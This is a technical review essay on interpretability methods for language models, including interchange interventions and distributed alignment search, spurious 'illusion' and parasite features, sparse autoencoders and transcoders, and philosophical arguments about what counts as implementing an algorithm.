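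| What the test checks | Copy p, compare with q | Copy q, compare with p |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Fits | Fits |
| Final answer and the stream after the next block | Fits | Fails |
| Final answer and what the next block adds | Fails | Fails |

The stricter version rules out variables that pass the block in the stream without being read, but not variables that the block reads and the network never uses. If the next block also wrote a copy of p into a third number that later layers ignored, the readout would recover p from that number, and we could again choose hidden states that make both checks succeed. The block would be reading p, but p's apparent effect on the answer would come entirely from φ.

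Checking every later block in the same way would tie the algorithm more closely to the network's ordinary computation, but an unrestricted φ would still leave us free to choose the swapped states. Requiring φ to be linear removes much of that freedom, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter et al.) found that linear maps can produce spurious features too.

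## Can an intervention make later layers respond to something they normally ignore?

Swapping one coordinate under a linear alignment map measures how far the source and the base differ along one direction in the hidden state, then moves the base's state by a matching amount. If the output changes, later layers respond to the movement, but they may still ignore the difference that determined its size.

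### Directions that the next step discards

The null space of a matrix W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to a hidden state h doesn't change W's output, because W(h + v) = Wh. A matrix with many more inputs than outputs has a large null space. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block's output matrix turns the activations of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in those activations affect nothing later.

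Only the output matrix reads an MLP's neurons, so later layers can't recover anything that matrix ignores. In the residual stream, later blocks may still read a direction that one block ignores. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) extend the definition of a null space from matrices to any function ψ. The behavioural null space of ψ, for a set X of hidden states, contains every v such that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X. Often ψ is the whole remaining network. A change can then leave the output the same but alter what some layer in between computes, so whether a change counts as ignored depends on which part of the network ψ covers.

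### Joining a discarded direction to a dormant one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network. The network turns an input x into the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output doesn't depend on h₁, although h₁ varies with the input. The paper calls h₂ dormant because it could change the output but is always 0.

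Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| What we swap | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two states differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂. A swap along the diagonal changes h₁ and h₂ by 2 each, so a difference in h₁, which the output ignores, activates the dormant h₂. The result is the same as swapping h₃. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

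They looked for it in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Some attention heads write into the stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between the two groups, and earlier research had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in this block's neurons that carries the position, and another in the residual stream. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 per cent means that no preference remains:

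| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP block's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part inside the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

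Swapping every neuron slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, while swapping a single direction removed almost half of it.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that hidden states naturally vary in directions that the next matrix discards, so a faithful direction can lie partly in the null space. Their example is h₃. The output weights (0, 2, 1) give zero for the vector (0, −1, 2), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Swapping along only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This obviously faithful direction would therefore look like an illusion by the test that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2.

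This calculation depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues report that the original code rescales it to length 1. With that change, the swap gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make h₃ look worse, but h₃ now passes, and so does the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The network outputs a single number, so only one direction is perpendicular to the null space, and both candidates reduce to it. The test therefore doesn't distinguish them in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 directions remain outside the null space.

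The two groups agree that the distinction is somewhat arbitrary in the toy network, because rotating the coordinates can give the diagonal the role of h₃. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real model the rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to need explaining. The learned MLP direction flipped 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The preference measure can also change while the model's answers stay the same. For example, a fall in the probability of the correct name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent would count as a reduction of about half. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with effects this size would reliably flip the answer.

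Swapping all the neurons seems to give the most informative result. The swap gives later layers all the information about the source that this block would normally supply, yet the model's answer does not move towards the source's. The success of the learned direction is therefore not evidence that later layers normally get the position from this block. Makelov and colleagues mention that the block may carry the position twice, with opposite effects that cancel. Even then, later layers would normally receive only the sum.

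### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general test. It proves that for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping one part can therefore change the output more than swapping the whole state only if swapping the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the source and base differ by (1, 0) and the output equals the second coordinate. Swapping the whole state doesn't change the output, but swapping only the part along one diagonal changes it by 1/2, and swapping only the part along the other changes it by −1/2.

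They mapped six models of up to a billion parameters, training a DAS direction for each part of the sentence at every second layer. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites, the learned direction moved the output significantly further than swapping the whole state did. At 4,300 sites, the direction moved the output even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with the state at another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. The median was 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input, but one in ten exceeded 43 per cent.

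In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film review. Swapping the verb's whole state at layer 10 produced 9 per cent of the full effect, while swapping the learned direction produced 86 per cent. Almost all of the direction's extra effect disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights fixed, because the direction swap had made the last word attend more to the verb. In the first layer that could read the changed state, no head's attention to the verb rose by more than 0.02. The larger rise came one layer later, so checking only the next attention block would have missed it.

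### Hidden states that no input produces

An interchange can also create a state that the network would never reach by itself. If all the states of some class lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, taking one coordinate from (1, 0) and the other from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 away. Grant and colleagues call such states divergent and found them in all three common methods they examined, including DAS. They consider divergence harmless to many claims if it stays in the behavioural null space, but pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a neuron or direction that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the same class.

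In their example, three ReLU neurons add up to a positive number for inputs of class A and to zero for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B states raises the sum to 0.5, so the network answers A as intended. But the whole 0.5 comes from a neuron that no ordinary input activates. When they add a context signal and a third possible answer, C, the same neuron causes the altered state to lead to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas ordinary inputs need a signal above 1.25. Tests that used only weaker signals would not reveal this problem.

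Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether DAS would use them. The planted neurons were inactive on every test prompt and sat two or four layers after the intervention. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways in three of the four designs, those in which individual neurons left their normal range. An optimiser that searches for any direction that works will apparently use a planted pathway if that is easier than using the model's own.

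Without planted pathways, the results were much more reassuring. Liu and Chen confined each later MLP neuron they checked to its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. For standard interventions, at most 0.8 per cent of successes relied heavily on activity outside the normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 per cent of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such activity when they barred it from the direction it had originally found.

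On planted pathways, this check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the false successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when only the combination of neurons was unusual. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss changes in attention like those that Tanyel and Ayvaz found. So the low rate in unmodified models is compatible with their many sites where a part does more than the whole.

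### A gender neuron that controls verbs

A false feature can arise without a dormant direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender as −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. No weights lead out of the neuron, so the model behaves as before. Yet it can now appear to follow the absurd rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

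An alignment map produces this appearance by joining the neuron to the direction that controls the verb's number. A swap then measures the difference in gender and moves the state along the number direction. When the source is "The woman" and the base is "The man next to the counter", the model continues with "are".

The gender neuron is disconnected, like h₁ in the toy network, but the model uses the number direction all the time. A real model would also use the gender direction, for example to choose between "he" and "she". Sutter and colleagues therefore define a parasite feature more broadly than an illusion. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates inputs into two groups (a discriminative direction) with one that controls an output (a steering direction), when the model handles the two independently.

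They admit that independence is hard to define, but offer two conditions they think are usually sufficient. One is that the features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the point along the steering direction where the output changes.

### When a linear map can join two directions

If d is the discriminative direction, swapping one coordinate under a linear map gives

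h_new = h_base + (d · (h_source − h_base)) w

where w is the direction in which the swap moves the state. A rotation forces w to equal d. A general invertible linear map can use almost any w, as long as d · w = 1. If the steering direction s is perpendicular to d, the proof uses w = d + λs and chooses λ so that swaps between groups change the output while swaps within a group do not.

The theorem has three conditions:

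- Every state scores above δ_disc along d in one group and below −δ_disc in the other.
- The output is one answer whenever the score along s is above δ_steer, and the other whenever it is below −δ_steer.
- The directions d and s are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between δ_steer and the size of any state's steering score, "max" is the largest size of any steering score, and "spread" is the largest difference along d within a group.

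For example, suppose that gender scores have absolute values between 0.9 and 1.1, number scores have absolute values between 2 and 3, and δ_steer is 1. The gap is 1 and the spread is 0.2, so the left side is 5. The right side is 4/1.8, or about 2.2, so any λ between 2.2 and 5 works. With λ = 3, a swap between genders moves the number score by at least 5.4, enough to take even a score of −3 to 2.4. A swap within a gender moves it by at most 0.6, so a score of −2 stays below −1.

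The proof for swaps within a group also assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answers when nothing is swapped, which the theorem doesn't list as a condition. This is true of a model that adds correctly, but not for the absurd verb rule, because a competent model continues "The woman" with "is", and no alignment map can change an ordinary run. For that rule, the construction is reliable only for swaps between genders.

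Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. Even limiting φ to rotations therefore doesn't remove the problem.

### Parasites in trained models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole state and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates. They then swap the first of those two. In pythia-1b, such maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, most strongly at layer 4. Rotations alone had some effect but were less consistent.

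The addition task is more worrying, because a researcher might well believe the result. Llama3.1-8b adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for doing so stores whether to carry a one. Rotations had not revealed this variable, but the more flexible maps revealed something that behaved like it, most clearly at layer 20. If the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, successfully swapping the carry variable changes the answer from 91 to 81.

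To see what the maps captured, they moved hidden states to points across the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. In both tasks, one diagonal separated the inputs and the other controlled the output. When they did the same for genuine subject-verb number agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by a number other than 10. No sensible addition algorithm would add 7 when the ones digits produce a carry, but maps for every number from 1 to 9 succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper, because the same method succeeds with both the sensible variable and nine absurd ones.

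Finally, they removed the two-dimensional space from the hidden state at layer 20 and let the model continue:

| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The space the map had found | 98.8% |
| Random two-dimensional spaces (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If the ones digits are random, 45 per cent of sums need a carry, and a model that never carried would get all of those wrong. Removing the space lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. That is still somewhat more than random removals cause, so the space may contribute a little.

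Sutter and colleagues caution that models can compensate for what researchers remove, as GPT-2's backup heads do. They regard the small drop as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the space. The model might also store the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly. They could not run this test on the verb rule because the model doesn't follow that rule.

### Would checking the next block expose a parasite?

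None of these papers uses the next block to test for parasite features, but their examples suggest how such a test would turn out. It would easily expose the added gender neuron, because if we change only that neuron, the next block and every later block add exactly what they added before. We have to change the neuron by itself because the full swap also moves the state along the number direction, and the next block may well respond to that.

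A gender direction in a real model could pass the same check. The next block might use gender to prepare for a later "he" or "she", so it would respond even though gender doesn't affect the verb. Including more layers doesn't help if any response counts, since the model's choice of pronoun would also change. We have to test whether changing gender alone changes the verb's number, which requires running the network to its output.

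The maps of the two-dimensional space come close to this test. In the parasitic cases, moving the inputs along the diagonal that separates them was not enough to move them into the other output region. A negative result could still be misleading if the model stores the same variable in several directions, because changing one copy might have little effect.

### How trained networks respond to arbitrary changes

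All of these interventions use directions that someone chose or trained to change the output. Trained networks respond much less to most small changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak and colleagues (2024) gradually changed the hidden state after the first layer from one prompt's to another's and measured the change in the output. They found large stable regions where the output barely changes. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with training and model size.

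A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, but hundreds or thousands of gates, which control neuron activity, changed sign along it. A reader made of a few blocks could therefore detect many changes that barely affect the final output.

The flat stretches around a hidden state are also called activation plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compares plateaus around real states with those around artificial states built from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that reconstructs hidden states from a few active features at a time. It also describes Gurnee's finding that replacing an early hidden state with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random state at the same distance from the original. Later work found the reconstruction errors less unusual when compared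 with more realistic baselines, but distance alone evidently doesn't determine how much a network responds.

Stable regions are good evidence against encodings that depend on tiny differences, such as a variable stored in the tenth binary digit of one activation. Flipping that digit will usually leave the state in the same region.

Stable regions are much weaker evidence against encodings that come from an alignment map, because the map determines where the swapped states go. A parasitic swap is designed to move the state past the point where the output changes. Large stable regions even help an unrestricted map, since they contain many different states that all produce the required answer.

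A small change to the hidden state also doesn't show that an intervention used the model's normal route. On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen found that interventions that succeeded through planted pathways tended to produce hidden states closer to natural ones than interventions that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. They suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

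## Do features fitted to the output differ from features fitted to nearby layers?

Interchanges and probes start from a variable that a researcher has already named, whereas feature-learning methods search a hidden state for directions that might be worth naming. Some of these methods fit features to the state itself, while others fit them to what the next MLP block adds or to the model's final output. Comparing the results shows how much the features depend on which of these targets the researcher chooses.

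The most common method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds a hidden state h from a long list of feature strengths z:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Each column of D is the direction that one feature contributes. There are many more features than numbers in h, but training penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once.

### Three targets for one autoencoder

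Researchers normally train an SAE to make ĥ as close as possible to h. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, object that a feature can then earn its place by explaining variation that the model never uses. They compared three losses, always keeping the language model's own weights frozen:

- **Local:** ‖h − ĥ‖² + φ Σ zᵢ
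- **Output only:** KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ zᵢ
- **Output and later layers:** KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ zᵢ + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖ĥₖ − hₖ‖²

y is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, and ŷ is the distribution it gives when ĥ replaces h. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are and is zero only if they are identical. In the third loss, hₖ is the state at layer k when the model uses the original h, and ĥₖ is the state there when ĥ replaces it. The SAE sits at layer l, and the sum covers the hidden layers after it. A layer here contains both an attention and an MLP block, and L is the number of layers. The numbers φ and β set the weight of each term.

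The main experiments used the state entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, counting from 0, and SAEs with 46,080 features. To compare the features, Braun and colleagues picked three SAEs that damaged the model's predictions about equally:

| Training target | Active features per token | Features ever active | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
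| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The unmodified model's loss is 3.139. Among SAEs with about 40 active features each, the local one raised the loss by 0.228, the output-only one by 0.099 and the third by 0.124.

An SAE trained on the output will naturally preserve the output better, so comparing the features is more informative. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate features for "by" in "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by", while the SAE trained on the output and later layers had features that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. At layer 10, the two SAEs differed most in a cluster with 593 features from the local SAE and only two from the other. These features all pointed away from a direction along which the states vary strongly, mainly because the first token's state is an extreme outlier. The SAE trained on the output and later layers reproduced this direction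 accurately at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). Replacing the state's component along this direction with one from other text, at every position after the first, barely changed the output, so the local SAE had apparently used hundreds of features for variation that hardly matters to later layers.

### The same output by a different route

Matching the output doesn't guarantee that the later layers compute it in the usual way. In the earlier small network, three blocks each add u to the score and a fourth adds 4v. Suppose an SAE replaces the starting state (v, u, 0) with (0, 0, 3u + 4v). The blocks now add nothing, but the final score is always correct because the replacement state already contains it.

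The output-only loss is the same for this shortcut as for an accurate reconstruction, but the later states differ. If v and u are both 1, the score normally goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and finally 7, whereas with the shortcut it is 7 throughout. The penalty on feature strengths discourages the shortcut here, because 3u + 4v is larger than u + v, but would favour it if the blocks' weights were small enough.

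In GPT-2 small, the output-only SAE produced much larger errors than the local one at every later layer. Part of this error came from length, because blocks normalise their input and an SAE can therefore shrink the state without changing its direction. After the first token, the output-only SAE's states at layer 6 had on average 31 per cent of their original length, compared with 92 per cent for the local SAE. Correcting for length made the later states match much better, but the output-only SAE still had the largest errors.

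Large errors at later layers are still weak evidence of a different route. If an SAE drops a direction that no later block reads, that direction will be missing from the stream at every later layer without affecting the computation. Comparing what each block adds would distinguish this harmless loss from a real change. Braun and colleagues found stronger evidence when they trained again with a different random seed. The output-only features changed a lot, so many sets of features can produce the same output, while the features from the other two losses were much more consistent.

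The third loss largely fixed both problems. In the last layers, its errors were very close to those of the local SAE. However, Braun and colleagues acknowledge that matching later states may encourage features that matter less to the output. Transformer blocks add to the stream, so a direction that later blocks don't read remains part of every later state the SAE has to match. The SAE at layer 10 may have been able to ignore the strongly varying direction because β was only 0.05 there, compared with 2.5 at layer 6.

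### Weighting directions by their effect on the next layer

The local interaction basis, which Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The Local Interaction Basis*, appears to use a much nearer reader. It re-describes the state in new coordinates, with no more of them than the state has numbers. It first drops directions along which the states hardly vary and rescales the rest to equal variance. Then it computes the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how much each feature of the next layer changes when each coordinate changes slightly, and averages over the data:

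M = average of JᵀJ

The eigenvectors of M with large eigenvalues are the directions that affect the next layer most. The method drops eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero and scales the others by their importance. It works backwards from the last layer, so a direction's importance depends on how much it affects the features of the next layer that matter later.

A layer in this method also passes the residual stream along, so in the small network the method would keep v from the start, even though the first three blocks don't use it. v matters because block 4 uses it, and the copied stream carries that importance back one step at a time. At the input to block 4, the method would drop u, because nothing uses it from there on.

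Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a global version that measures effects on the final layer directly. In a small transformer trained to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113, they counted how many connections between features the model needs to stay at least 99.9 per cent accurate. With the local version, it needed 133 connections across the attention block and 82 across the MLP block. With the global version, it needed 131 and 82.

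This result is weak evidence that the next layer and the whole remaining network are equally good for deciding what a hidden state encodes, because the two versions are not really independent. If every layer were linear, the chain rule would make their matrices M identical, since the local version already multiplies in the importance of everything that follows, so only nonlinearity can make them differ. The result mainly shows that a researcher can approximate the effect on the output step by step, which takes less compute.

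Across five versions of the addition model, the local interaction basis left three apparently irrelevant features in the state between attention and the MLP, compared with 14 for principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance alone. But on GPT-2 small, the local interaction basis produced features that were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, a case the method can't represent.

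### Transcoders take one MLP block as the reader

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to imitate an MLP block with input h:

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖² + φ Σ zᵢ

Each feature has one vector that determines how strongly it responds to h and another that it adds to the stream. Information in h that the MLP doesn't use doesn't help the prediction, so it doesn't need a feature. Information that the MLP processes can get a feature even if no later layer uses the result. A transcoder for block 1 of the small network would have a feature for u but none for v.

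If every feature were free, the methods would treat a direction in the hidden state roughly as follows. The table is an inference from their objectives, not a measured result:

| Method | No later block reads it | Only the next MLP reads it, with no effect on the output | The next MLP ignores it, but a later block uses it for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local SAE | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
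| Output-only SAE | Can drop it | Can drop it | Keeps it |
| SAE for output and later layers | Tends to keep it | Tends to keep it | Keeps it |
| Local interaction basis | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Transcoder | Can drop it | Keeps it | Can drop it |

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used each feature's reading and writing vectors to trace connections. If one feature writes in a direction that a later feature reads, the dot product of those two vectors gives the strength of the direct link for every input. They also compared a feature's reading vector with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary. One feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small matched "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski" most strongly, which suggests that it detects mainly Polish surnames. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41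 of 50 transcoder features and in 38 of 50 features from an SAE trained on the MLP's input. The links between features are calculated from the transcoder, so they describe the model only as well as the transcoder imitates it.

Researchers still use transcoders for single MLP blocks, for instance in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), but the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs. Shi and colleagues point out that the Gemma Scope project found the opposite at six layers of Gemma 2 2B, and that different amounts of tuning may explain the conflict.

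In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) improved the transcoder by adding a linear shortcut from its input to its output. Substituting this skip transcoder into Gemma 2 2B raised the model's loss by 0.53 per cent, compared with 1.60 per cent for an SAE trained on the MLP's output. On Pythia-160M, with 32 active features, the increases were 0.73 per cent for the skip transcoder, 1.10 for the SAE and 1.23 for a plain transcoder. The advantage in accuracy therefore came from the shortcut, although both kinds of transcoder had more interpretable features than the SAE.

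Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared learned features with known ones. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time, so the block's output is exactly a weighted sum of eight known vectors. The average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest learned one was 0.709 for a transcoder and 0.465 for an SAE trained on the block's output. The SAE could in principle have represented the true vectors perfectly, so its objective seems to have favoured other features that reconstruct the output well. This result favours fitting features to a computation, but the model is tiny, and the experiment didn't include an SAE trained on the final output.

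### Does the difference survive better training?

Training on the output takes a lot of compute because every step runs the language model twice. To reduce this, Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on ordinary reconstruction for 475 million tokens, then used a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence for the last 25 million. The reconstruction term compares states at the SAE's own layer, unlike the later-layer term that Braun and colleagues used. On Gemma 2 2B, adding KL divergence only at the end usually preserved the model's predictions at least as well as using the mixture throughout. It did worse with only 20 active features, and with 160, reconstruction alone was about as good as using the mixture throughout.

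A rank-2 adapter, which updates only a very small part of the SAE's weights, gave more than half the improvement. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had instead adjusted the language model to suit a fixed SAE, which amounts to partly retraining the network that reads the SAE's output. Karvonen found that combining different adjustments brought little extra benefit. Much of a local SAE's damage to the output may therefore come from a simple, correctable error rather than from choosing the wrong features.

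Yet SAEs trained on the mixture from the start seemed to learn different features. They scored notably lower on several tests of whether features isolate human concepts, though they preserved the model's predictions about equally well. Karvonen suggests that training on neighbouring tokens, which output-based losses require, may have hurt these SAEs. Larger batches should reduce that problem, but they made little difference when Karvonen tried them in the short final stage. Alternatively, these features may be closer to what the model uses and harder for people to interpret.

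Karvonen also confirmed that the output doesn't fully determine the hidden state. Using KL divergence alone in the final stage preserved the predictions as well as using the mixture did, but reconstructed the states significantly worse.

Fitting features to the hidden state itself doesn't uniquely determine them either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its features strictly matched features in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. The paper also cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that reconstruction-trained SAEs learn substantially different features from different random seeds. The consistency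 of local features in GPT-2 small may therefore not extend to other models and kinds of SAE.

Shi and colleagues add that the 2024 savings should be measured against a better baseline. A redesigned SAE that separates whether a feature is active from how strongly it is active also roughly halved the number of active features, though it was trained only on reconstruction. Nobody has compared the two improvements under matched conditions.

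### Encoded variables can lack a feature of their own

All these methods choose features under a limit on how many can be active or how strong they can be, and they don't test whether a named variable is encoded. Suppose a variable contributes a to the hidden state along a direction that no other feature overlaps. A local SAE sets the feature's strength z by minimising (a − z)² + φz, which gives z = a − φ/2, or zero if a is below φ/2. With φ = 0.4, the SAE assigns a strength of 0.8 to a contribution of 1 and zero to a contribution of 0.15. A neuron in the next block could still respond to either contribution if its weights were large enough.

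A variable can also be spread over many features, as "by" was in the local SAE. In a skip transcoder, a variable that the block passes on linearly may need no feature, because the linear shortcut can carry it. With or without a "plural" feature in the dictionary, we still need an intervention to test whether later layers use the subject's number.

The features a dictionary does contain need the same kind of test. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) switches off the most active ones and measures the change in the output with KL divergence, which it uses for evaluation rather than training. Such checks are necessary because good scores can be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their feature directions had barely moved from their random starting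 values.

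## What besides a shorter reader could exclude gerrymandered encodings?

Philosophers have proposed several restrictions on mappings in reply to Searle and Putnam. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address first published in 1990, Searle (2002) argued that a wall is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same formal structure as the program. In 1988 Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof and replies to it.

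Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. Putnam divides seven minutes of the rock's history into one-minute stages. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can define A as any of its states from minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and B as any from minutes 2, 4 and 6. Under these definitions, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

Chalmers objects that these labels describe only a single run. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to B however it came to be in A, and follow the automaton's rules for transitions that never came up in those seven minutes. Interchange interventions test such claims about what a system would do under other conditions.

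Even this requirement excludes less than one might expect. Chalmers shows that if a system keeps a record of its inputs and contains a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it), it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. With these additions, a device that always outputs zero would implement a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result. The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* similarly assumes that the network solves the task and that its hidden states identify the input, so they can serve as the record.

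Chalmers requires a state to have several components, each in its own physical region and able to vary independently. A contrived system can meet this condition if every component records the entire previous state. But with three components, the record triples at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times longer, so such a system is physically impossible.

This limit protects neural networks less, because they have far fewer steps. Suppose each of three variables gets a third of one token's hidden state in GPT-2 small, which is 4,096 bits at 16 bits per number. Identifying one 20-token prompt takes about 312 bits. After one round of interchanges, a state can combine parts of three prompts. After rounds at three successive layers, it can combine parts of 27, which take about 8,400 bits to record. A map in which every variable records everything would by then need more than its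 4,096 bits per variable, but it would easily pass a test with a single round.

Requiring variables to occupy separate regions would exclude real encodings as well as gerrymandered ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard recall that researchers could not find separate sets of neurons for the variables A and B in the network trained on the shapes task, but a rotation was enough to reveal both.

### Does an implementation have to explain anything?

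Geiger, Harding and Icard use a circuit for the shapes task to illustrate a drawback of their minimal definition, which allows any map. One part of the circuit computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. No part computes whether the last pair matches, but a map can supply this variable by comparing the two results. To set the variable for the first pair to "equal", we would have to rewire the part that computes the final answer so that it depends only on the last two shapes. Under this definition, the circuit still counts as an implementation of the original algorithm, though they acknowledge that many people would deny it.

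They ask for more when the claim is supposed to explain behaviour. We usually see only a sample of what a system does, and we want to predict how it will handle new inputs or behave after further training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows once they can tell up from down. An explanatory map therefore has to assign new inputs to the right places in the algorithm, and it is less likely to do so the further it departs from how the system works.

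Other philosophers put the restriction into the definition of implementation. Some have suggested allowing only "natural" properties, and others have suggested requiring an account of what a state represents that doesn't depend on the algorithm. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts a mapping only if interventions on the algorithm's variables have lawful physical counterparts, which requires a system organised to update those variables. Its companion, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), connects the problem to Gualtiero Piccinini's complaint that arbitrary mappings make computation too easy to find.

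Requiring lawful counterparts wouldn't by itself exclude the maps in the theorem, because under those maps every permitted intervention has one. Excluding them depends on the further requirement that the network be "organised to update those very variables", and we would need another test to tell whether it is. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states. Searle thinks tighter definitions could rule out the claim that the wall is running WordStar, but wouldn't address the deeper problem that a physical state counts as computational only relative to someone's interpretation.

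This dispute matters less for hidden states than for minds. When researchers say that a hidden state encodes a variable, they are trying to explain or predict what the model does, and both sides want restricted maps for that purpose.

### Information, use and error

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises three criteria for representation that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property.

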